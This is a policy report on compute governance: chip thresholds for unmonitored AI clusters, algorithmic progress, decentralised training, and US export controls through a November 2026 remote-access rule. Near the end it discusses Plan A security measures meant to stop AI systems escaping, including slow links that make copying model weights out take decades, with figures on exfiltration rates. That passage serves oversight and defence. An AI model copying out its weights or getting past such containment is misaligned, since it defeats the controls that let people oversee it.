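The limit of sixteen H100s is also a compromise. According to the notes to *Article V*, that many chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own them, and a collection of old games consoles would not exceed the limit. A higher limit would make the prohibited training run too easy, while a lower one would be harder to enforce. MIRI admits that even sixteen chips is probably too few to monitor reliably, since satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 or more. The notes still leave open the option of cutting the limit to eight.

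The case for 64 also depends on algorithms improving only tenfold in fifty years. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold each year, as it has recently, training would take far less than 1,980 years. Someone with sixteen H100s could wait seven years, by which time a model as good as Grok 4 would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and then train it in a year. With 64 H100s, they could start about fifteen months earlier.

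So raising the limit from 16 chips to 64 would lose fifteen months if research continues at that speed. If research stopped completely, the choice between 16 and 64 would matter more for MIRI's limit of 10^24, and hardly at all for a repeat of Grok 4, which would take 64 chips about 500 years. The critic is right that a limit of 16 is much stricter than necessary to prevent another Grok 4 if there are no new algorithms, but MIRI is planning for the possibility that efforts to stop algorithmic research fail.

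### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues and MIRI both take the estimate of threefold progress a year from 2024 work by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a result requiring 9,000 chips this year would require 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. MIRI says newer data seem to show a much faster fall, but it gives no figure. The last two rows of the following table are therefore illustrations, and the first is close to this report's earlier estimate of a doubling every nine months.

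| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | What 16 H100s could match in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 1,600 of today's H100s |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3,900 of today's H100s |
| 5 times (illustration) | 1.4 years | 50,000 of today's H100s |
| 10 times (illustration) | 1 year | 1.6 million of today's H100s |

At the threefold annual rate, a fixed limit of sixteen H100s would in five years allow work that now takes well over 1,000 H100s, which is Aguirre's limit. A fixed limit of 1,000 would by then allow work that now takes 243,000.

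These averages include some large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A regulator who expected a steady threefold yearly fall would have had little warning.

The cost of the same chip performance has also fallen by about 30% a year, according to a study cited in Keep the Future Human. If that continued, the $500,000 needed for sixteen H100-equivalents would drop to about $84,000 in five years, and many more people could afford to buy up to the limit.

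A government can respond by lowering the threshold or by slowing the research. Scher and colleagues want to slow the research. Their agreement would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and approved training runs could use only methods from a list of older ones. (They call this a whitelist too, but it lists algorithms instead of data centers.) They recognise that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the alternative is worse because unchecked progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and a government would then have to watch those.

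They think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is a much weaker basis for enforcement than counting chips, because an inspector can't see whether a mathematician has thought of a new training method, and a good idea can fit in an email. However, the historical rate of algorithmic progress comes from a period when companies used enormous amounts of compute to test ideas. The rate would probably fall if they lost access to most of that compute, even without a research ban. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans on the rate to future work.

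The threshold therefore lasts only as long as the restrictions on research do. Aguirre doesn't propose such restrictions. He accepts that his caps will get harder to maintain as hardware improves, and that they may need to become tighter or may eventually become irrelevant.

### Models that already exist

All the times so far are for training a model from scratch. Someone who already has a capable model can skip most of that work.

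Post-training is further training of a model after the main run, for example to make it better at reasoning or at using software. It takes much less compute than the main run but can still add a lot of capability, so Scher and colleagues set a lower limit for it. *Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same limits in treaty language and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s would perform 10^23 operations, the post-training limit, in less than five months, or in about ten weeks at 8-bit precision. The two-year figure in the notes to *Article V* applies only to the limit of 10^24 operations. An unmonitored cluster of legal size could therefore exceed the post-training limit on a published model well within the length of a normal project. To make this take two years at 8-bit precision, the cluster limit would have to be between one and two H100s.

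The other plans treat post-training differently. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much compute they take. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would count all the compute that went into a model. If a company post-trained a model that had originally taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it could use another 10^26 FLOP before reaching the cap. If it trained a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's compute would count as well.

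This closes the gap only if the regulator knows which model the company started with. Sixteen busy chips look the same from outside whether they are improving a toy model or a stolen frontier model.

Running a finished model takes even less computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it produces. At half speed, sixteen H100s could produce up to 40,000 tokens a second, enough for 800 copies at fifty tokens a second each. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could run up to 50,000 copies. Memory limits would reduce these numbers in practice. Even so, sixteen H100s could run hundreds of copies of a frontier model as soon as somebody downloaded it, although they would need 1,980 years to repeat the training of such a model.

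A limit on training compute can't prevent this, because running a model involves no training. A density threshold does a little better, since it caps the number of copies at each unmonitored site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) similarly point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that anyone can download a published model, but running it at scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford.

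Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is meant to address this problem, but it would stop only very large operations. With the same model and half-speed chips, it would allow about five million copies. Whether that is safe depends on what each copy can do.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on stopping developers before they train a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, governments would have to control the model's use as well as further training, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive. Their agreement would let people go on using models trained before it took effect, so sixteen H100s is a safe limit only if none of those models is dangerous in the hands of someone with that many chips.

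### Many small sites

Since training can work over slow connections, a company could also respect the limit at every site and use a large number of sites.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute their own chips and nobody is in charge.

Large companies already train models across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described a system that trains over ordinary internet speeds and can mix older and newer chips in a single run. Companies spread training across sites mainly because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a chain of sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of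 optical fibre. With ten gigawatts between them, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

A regulator can handle this fairly easily, because each of those sites would be huge and would need to be on the whitelist anyway. The regulator only has to count together the sites that one company uses for one model, as the US test for "linked data centers" attempts to do.

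Decentralised training is harder to regulate because there is no operator to approve or inspect, but it is also much smaller in scale. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier training runs. The largest active network achieved about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in actual use, equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s running at half speed. The biggest data centers were about 300 times faster.

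These projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for so long, because somebody has to supply the chips. It compares the networks with two earlier ones:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4.
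- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI could pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from these that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that the frontier will probably stay ahead of them for the rest of this decade. Reaching the high end requires paying contributors as reliably as Bitcoin pays miners, which no AI network has shown it can do.

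Comparing a run with the frontier makes sense for a government worried about the most capable models, but it doesn't show whether runs will stay under a fixed limit. A run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is more than half of MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24, and with twentyfold yearly growth, runs would reach that threshold in two months. Even Epoch AI's cautious estimate of future growth implies runs of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times MIRI's threshold. The high estimate implies about 3 × 10^27, three times the ban threshold in the other two plans.

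A decentralised project that recruits strangers over the internet can't easily hide, and a government could prosecute its organisers. A rich company or a state that secretly runs many small sites is more worrying. The table below shows how many sites, each just under the threshold, such a company or state would need to finish a training run in 100 days. It assumes that the chips run at half speed and that spreading the work across sites doesn't slow it down.

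| Limit per site | Sites for 10^24 FLOP | Sites for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 15 | 7,200 |
| 100 H100s | 3 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 | 116 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 | 12 |

Splitting a training run across sites would make it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that moving from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one. A secret frontier run would then take perhaps twenty sites under a limit of 10,000, but more than 40,000 sites under a limit of sixteen. With that many sites, someone would surely talk. This is a strong argument for a low limit, and a better one than the time calculation for a single cluster.

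The low limit is much less effective against smaller training runs. Fifteen sites with sixteen H100s each would cost about $7.5 million and could fit in fifteen offices. Allowing for the losses, the number of sites needed might be nearer thirty. A determined company could manage that, so the limit of sixteen doesn't enforce the ban at 10^24 by itself.

Safety ultimately depends on the total number of chips outside monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If large data centers hold 99% of AI compute, as the summary of Plan A claims, the remaining 1% comes to 157,000 H100-equivalents. If one party could gather them all, they would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eleven weeks, before accounting for losses. *Article V* would therefore bring the vast majority of chips into monitored facilities as well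 as limiting clusters. Because people might assemble illegal clusters from single chips, it would also have governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of anything more powerful than one H100.

The most sceptical view is that none of this can work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. According to the review itself, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

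Mueller claims more than the argument proves. As Kryś and colleagues point out, training over slow connections changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce how many are needed. It usually increases the number. Forty thousand small sites still need more than half a million advanced chips, and those come from very few factories. The sceptics are right about a threshold that relies on spotting big buildings, but one that relies on tracking chips from the factory would be much less affected, at least until better algorithms made small numbers of chips sufficient.

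### Revising the threshold

Any fixed limit becomes less strict in effect over time, so someone must have the authority to change it. *Article IV* lets a technical secretariat change the limits on training runs, while the international agency in the same treaty would review the limit of sixteen chips. Aguirre would also have an international agency adjust his caps after discussion with the member states. The agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers found a way to guarantee safety. He suggests that the standard for this guarantee should be something close to mathematical proof.

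*Article IV* deals with exemptions separately. The treaty's executive council could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, but only by a two-thirds vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an exemption that the other wanted.

Neither *Article IV* nor Aguirre's appendix sets a timetable for reviewing the limit. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, that compute halves about every seven and a half months. A regulator would have to revise the limit at least that often to keep it from ever being more than twice as loose as intended. Governments rarely change technical rules so quickly. A regulator that reviews the limit yearly could set it at a third of the level it considers safe at the start of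 the year, so that it is still low enough at the end.

A published schedule could do the same automatically, for example by lowering the limit a little each month. Operators could plan ahead, and each reduction wouldn't need separate political approval. The schedule would still need an emergency procedure for inventions like the transformer.

The best evidence for a review would be direct measurement. The agency could keep a fixed set of tests and record the least compute anyone has used to train a model that passes them. *Article IV* would help by letting the agency demand copies of partly trained models from any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The agency could also train models at the limit, using the best published methods, and see what they can do. MIRI thinks scaling laws might support fairly solid predictions if progress in algorithms and data had really stopped. The agency's tests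 would not reveal secret improvements, which is a reason to set the limit below what those tests suggest.

The first reductions might come very soon after a treaty took effect. The notes to *Article V* describe an option in which governments register all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, all sites above 10,000 in the next thirty, and then smaller sites as they get better at finding them. The notes compare this with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But phased registration would give the owner of a small cluster weeks to hide it.

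The threshold can't keep falling forever. At the threefold rate, a limit that starts at sixteen H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years to keep the same effect. A limit of 1,000 H100s would reach that point in a little over six years. After that, the regulator would be licensing individual chips, and eventually gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

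## What happened when the United States tried lists and thresholds?

The United States opened a whitelist for foreign data centers in September 2024 and abolished it in November 2026. In between, it wrote a worldwide system of compute quotas that it never enforced. The rule now in force sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, for the compute that a data center abroad supplies to companies from China and certain other countries. It does not limit how much compute anyone may own or gather in one place.

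All of these measures are export controls, so they apply to advanced AI chips abroad that use American technology, but not to data centers inside the United States.

### The Data Center VEU programme

By 2024, American companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). An operator that expanded its data center in stages might need several licences. On 30 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered an alternative by letting operators apply to become validated end users (VEUs). If an operator passed, American exporters could ship to its approved sites under one general authorisation.

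BIS already ran a VEU programme for other goods and adapted it for data centers. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application. They looked at the level of technology involved, the operator's customers and its plan for complying with the rules, among other things. BIS could also demand:

- strong physical security and cybersecurity
- access for officials to review the site
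- regular reports on how the data center was operating
- assurances from the government of the host country.

In return, the operator got a predictable supply of chips and could move equipment between its approved sites. BIS committed to publishing the name and location of each approved data center in the export regulations.

This was a real whitelist, but it had no threshold. An operator that stayed off the list could still buy chips with ordinary licences, though with more paperwork and delay. The benefit of joining was therefore fairly modest, given that the operator might have to let officials of a foreign government into its buildings.

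It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center. Katten, Holland & Knight and A&O Shearman all described the programme's abolition without naming a site that held the status. BIS folded the original version into a much larger scheme after less than four months, which may not have been enough time for four departments to finish a review.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement depending on the country. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota.

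The rule gave buyers in these middle countries four ways to obtain chips.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s |
| Ordinary licences | Buyers without VEU status | About 50,000 H100s for the whole country up to 2027 |
| National VEU | A company approved to build in one country | About 320,000 H100s in that country by the end of 2027 |
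| Universal VEU | An approved company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies | 25% of its own compute outside those countries, and 7% in any one of the middle countries |

An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half its compute in the United States. If it owned a million H100s, it had to keep at least 500,000 there and could put up to 250,000 in the middle countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

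This was the closest the United States has come to combining a whitelist with a threshold. Small buyers needed no approval, and approved companies could buy far more than anyone else. One company with national status could eventually install six times as many chips as all the ordinary licence holders in the same country combined, so operators had a much stronger reason to meet the security standards than under the original programme. But the limits applied to companies and countries, not to clusters, so an approved operator could put its whole allowance in one building.

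The small-order exception also left a large loophole, because small orders didn't count towards the national quota. A hundred companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 H100s in a year, for a total of 170,000, more than three times the quota. A smuggler could have exploited this with shell companies, and BIS would have had to work out which buyers were really separate.

Supporters could say that the rule kept most of the world's AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and that fixed numbers let companies plan. Opponents objected to quotas on friendly countries, including several NATO members, and warned that customers who couldn't get American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had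 to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

So nobody found out whether the quotas would have worked. But the episode is evidence that friendly governments and chip companies may strongly resist a worldwide limit they had no part in negotiating.

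The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months but went unenforced. Parts of it restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster says companies could not be sure which of those parts still applied.

### Selling chips to China

BIS then loosened the controls. In January 2026, it began to consider sales to China case by case for chips within limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

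Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and doesn't qualify. AMD's MI325X is one of the best chips that do. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts its TPP at 20,919, less than half a percent under the limit.

A chip that meets the performance limits must also be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not hold up American orders. For each product, the seller can ship to China no more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, partly so that banned users can't reach the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their specifications.

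With the laboratory test, BIS doesn't have to trust the maker's figures, but the test doesn't show what happens after delivery. Only the customer screening addresses that, and the buyer does the screening.

Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to support a Chinese chip industry, and that the revenue helps American companies stay ahead. The main objection is the amount of compute involved, since CFR based its 250% estimate on these sales. The policy also does not limit how many of the chips can go into one cluster.

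### A list of names for the UAE

In July 2026, the United States returned to a whitelist for one country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE had been on lists of countries that posed a risk of diversion, which means passing goods on to a forbidden user. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable group and named particular parties there that could receive advanced chips without a licence.

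Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) describes three kinds of recipient on the list: UAE government agencies (excluding state-owned companies), certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and some UAE companies that have applied to BIS and won approval. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) counts eight large American technology companies and two UAE companies. The two UAE companies' approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews them, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

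The list shows that a whitelist of operators can work in law without a huge bureaucracy. It is short, and a supplier can check it in a minute. An expiry date is also sensible because it makes BIS review an operator again.

The weak point is how a company gets onto the list. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) criticizes the requirement that private companies in the UAE go through an "undefined advisory opinion process". An operator that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether BIS has applied it fairly. Investment was a consideration as well as security. The approvals stem from a May 2025 agreement in which the UAE promised to match its AI projects with investment in American ones. That may be good economic policy, but such investment doesn't show whether an operator in the UAE will keep chips away from a forbidden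 user.

The UAE list names companies, whereas the Data Center VEU programme was to name sites. Suppliers can use the UAE list to check who may receive chips, but inspectors couldn't use it to find where the chips are.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly in the ranking of chip importers as American controls on China tightened. Data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers over the internet. The chips never entered China, and BIS had never clearly said that such rentals were illegal.

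BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November to stop it. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented. This one came into force on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this suggests a disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule at all.

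The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in listed countries. The listed countries are those under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Katten names 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in another country also counts if its ultimate parent company is based in a listed country.

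Twelve million TPP is a small amount of compute by industry standards. It takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks to exceed it. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much TPP.

Running at half their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about ten months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and over forty years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's. If BIS only wanted to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad, the threshold could be far higher. A low threshold makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit how many copies of a finished model these companies can run, or expects them to rent from many data centers at once.

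### Counting the compute

The threshold depends on how much compute the covered customers receive, regardless of the data center's size. But law firms describe the count differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten refers to the amount supplied to one company and advises operators to keep a count for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the data center is over the limit on the first reading and well under it on the second.

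The same limit covers "linked data centers", which share work or resources over a network. If an operator provides 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites, the total counts as 900 and its suppliers need a licence. They wouldn't need a licence if the sites were properly separate, because each site would have its own limit of 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest.

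This test works best when one operator owns all the sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and connect them itself, using training methods that tolerate slow links. The sites might then count as linked because they would be working as one, but each operator would know only about the 700 H100s it had rented out.

BIS also announced a new interpretation of an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" based in one of the listed countries. BIS now says this requirement has always applied to chips shipped to a data center abroad if a company based in one of those countries rents more than half of the data center's compute.

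| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |

The second test has no minimum size, so it could apply to a single server. Because BIS claims that the test dates from 2023, companies that thought they were obeying the law may have been breaking it for three years. BIS tells them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and National Law Review is openly scornful of the idea that the ban was there all along. The wording gives BIS an argument, since shipping something "for" a company can mean more than shipping it "to" that company. But applying that reading retroactively is harsh, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export.

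### Who must know what

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware that one is highly probable. This would normally give suppliers a reason not to ask questions. In the November rule, BIS removes that incentive by expecting the supplier to collect the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

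The strongest part of the rule is that it makes chip companies refuse to sell to secretive data centers. BIS can't inspect every data center in the world, but it can easily punish the small number of sellers who handle the first stage of enforcement.

But the checks have to extend well beyond the company that buys the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes customers from other countries that use the compute to train models for a company in a listed country, or merely supply it with models. Suppose a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and sells access to its model to customers around the world, including a Chinese manufacturer. It is hard to see how the chip seller would find out about that manufacturer, or decide how many of the 1,000 H100s are being used to serve it.

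The duty also continues after the sale. A data center that starts with no covered customers and later signs a large Chinese customer needs permission, even if it bought its chips second-hand. The rule still covers chips that are built into a server in another country, and it doesn't exempt American operators abroad. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs a licence for specified goods.

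Data centers that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, ninety days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those without one "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that nobody knows what will happen to an operator that applies promptly but is still waiting at the deadline, or which factors BIS will weigh in considering an application.

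### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center can provide any amount of compute for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, for example on shopping sites and social media apps. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer and the amount of compute. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify for this exemption.

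The exemption lets Chinese shopping and video companies keep a service that has little to do with frontier AI. It is hard to police because, unlike every other part of the rule, it depends on what the chips are computing. The system must be used exclusively for recommendations, but a cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model on the same chips at night, and a supplier in another country has no obvious way to check.

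BIS may not have settled how long the exemption lasts. Katten found that a passage in the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by giving operators serving recommender systems ninety days before they need a licence.

### Five countries and the chip designers

A separate provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it can add others. When reviewing applications, it will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates.

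Companies with an American parent don't need this licence, so an American cloud company can fill a data center in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian competitor needs one even for a single server. This exemption favours American business and relies on nationality being a decent guide to who will divert chips. Suppliers to the exempt companies must report each month on what they shipped. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the chip model, its TPP and the quantity. For a density threshold, these reports are more useful than the exemption, because they give BIS the start of a register of which companies in these countries have received chips.

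The UAE keeps its special treatment. Companies on the July list still need no licence for ordinary deliveries, and according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS will presume approval for the others. But Legal 500 notes that the new restrictions on data centers also apply to listed companies. For example, a listed company needs permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer.

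BIS also tightened its control over who designs chips, because a Chinese company could otherwise design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. For designers in certain countries, the November rule removes some of the ways a factory can rebut the presumption BIS introduced in January 2025. It also requires a licence before a factory can hand over a restricted chip, anywhere in the world, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized".

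Only companies based in Taiwan or one of two groups of favoured countries can become authorised designers. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israel, a close American ally with a large chip design industry, so Israeli designers of restricted chips need approved status or a licence. Under the same wording, a designer in the UAE, which joined one of the favoured groups in July, might qualify. A list of designers is still easier to enforce than a list of data centers, because so few factories can make the chips.

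### Does BIS have the authority?

The November rule may go beyond what the law allows. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS power over exports, but no chip crosses a border when a data center in Malaysia rents computing time to a company in Shanghai. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services. The bill has not become law, and BIS's support for it suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

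The rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data center with too many covered customers, and shipping chips is plainly an export. Governments have long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, so this part of the rule looks fairly secure.

Data centers that already have their chips are a harder case. BIS says that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is a "transfer (in-country)" and needs authorisation. This has a basis in the export regulations, which define such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user within a foreign country. But a customer who rents computing time doesn't take possession of anything, and a court might decide that the data center is still the end user. The legal basis for the ninety-day deadline is weaker still, because an operator that has served the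 same Chinese customer for two years hasn't changed the end use or the end user. WilmerHale also observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

A rule that BIS might not be able to defend in court can still affect behaviour, because a data center that expects to buy more American chips next year has a strong reason to comply.

### Approving sites or checking customers

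The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its quotas and its controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also abolished the Data Center VEU programme, which ended the advance approval of trusted data centers, although the general VEU programme for other goods continues. Outside the countries where every shipment needs a licence, BIS now sets no limit on the number of chips a data center can have, unless it serves customers BIS considers unacceptable.

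Prior approval suits facts such as a building's security, location and ownership, which change slowly and which officials can check before any chips arrive. Customers can change in an afternoon, so a rule about customers needs constant checking. But prior approval delays every honest operator to catch a few dishonest ones, and BIS needs enough staff to review them all. The customer rule leaves most data centers in allied countries alone and makes the industry do most of the checking. The reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule helps explain why the government preferred this approach.

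The customer rule is also easier to evade, because a Chinese company can hide its identity behind a broker or a new subsidiary more easily than it can hide a building. Even if BIS finds out, the customer may already have finished its training run and downloaded the model.

There is a case for restricting rented compute less tightly. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the operator can cut it off the same day, whereas nobody outside China can cut off a company that has bought H200s and installed them in Shenzhen. Yet the United States has been willing to consider sales of H200s to China since January 2026, while its latest rule makes renting them abroad harder. One defence of this policy is that a Chinese company can rent better chips than it can buy, and that requiring a licence lets BIS set conditions on the rental. BIS will review applications for large-scale remote access case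 by case, even for chips that it would normally refuse to license for sale to China. The policy may therefore be more consistent than it looks, depending on which licences BIS grants.

Neither approach, as the United States has used it, would show whether someone was training a dangerous system. A company in Norway could gather 100,000 H100s for its own use without triggering the November rule, but another company there with only 1,000 would need permission to rent 800 of them to a Chinese games studio. A Chinese company could also look for compute in the United States, because, according to National Law Review, nothing in the text of the rule covers data centers there.

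## What must an operator prove, and who should keep the list?

An operator should have to prove who controls its site, which chips it holds, who is renting them and that intruders can't get in. Inspectors could check most of that today. Proving what the chips are computing is much harder, and most methods for it are unfinished. An export agency could reasonably keep the list if the aim is to deny chips to a rival. If the aim is oversight, an international agency would be fairer, but the United States and China could probably set up a joint body sooner.

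### An application, step by step

Suppose a company wants to add a new data center with 20,000 H100s to the whitelist and plans to rent out most of them. The chips cost about $800 million, and the servers draw 25.5 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Three proposals would require most of what an operator's application to the whitelist would contain. Plan A would require registration, inspection and strong defences against cyberattack, according to Astral Codex Ten. Sites that train AI would also have to publish basic information about their work and be able to prove which code they are running. Scher and colleagues would put every cluster of more than sixteen H100s in a monitored facility. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would have cloud companies secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules.

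| What the operator must show | Who asks for it | One way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls the site | Plan A | Share registers, leases and loan agreements |
| Physical security | Plan A, Heim and colleagues | Entry logs, seals on racks, an unannounced visit |
| Cybersecurity | Plan A, Heim and colleagues | Network plans and the results of a test attack |
| How many chips it has, and of what kind | Plan A, Scher and colleagues | Serial numbers, sales records and power readings |
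| Who the tenants are | Heim and colleagues | Contracts, bills and proof of who owns each tenant |
| The size of training runs | Plan A | Usage logs, compared with the public entry |
| Access for inspectors | Plan A, Scher and colleagues | A visit to the racks |
| A way to stop the work | Plan A, Heim and colleagues | A trial shutdown |

Ownership comes first because several companies may share control of one data center. A landlord may own the building, a leasing firm may own the chips, and a cloud company may hold the contracts with customers. The list should name the company that can cut a user off, because that power makes approval worthwhile. The application should still name the others, because a lender, for example, might seize 20,000 chips after a missed payment and hold them without approval. Heim and colleagues also put the duties on the legal entity that runs the data centers instead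 of on the buildings. They would include companies that supply compute only to themselves, so that an AI developer can't escape the duties by calling its use internal.

Security protects the chips and model weights from theft, and under Plan A it also keeps AI systems from escaping. *Introducing Plan A*, another post on the same blog, describes searching people for USB drives when they enter or leave, and using network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

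That condition would severely limit how many users a site could serve. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. For copying it to take twenty years, the link could carry only about 13 kilobits per second, enough text for about six users at fifty tokens a second each. At the 2 megabits per second needed to serve a thousand users, the whole model could be copied out in 46 days. So at a site that serves the public, somebody would have to check that the outgoing data are answers to users and not pieces of the model.

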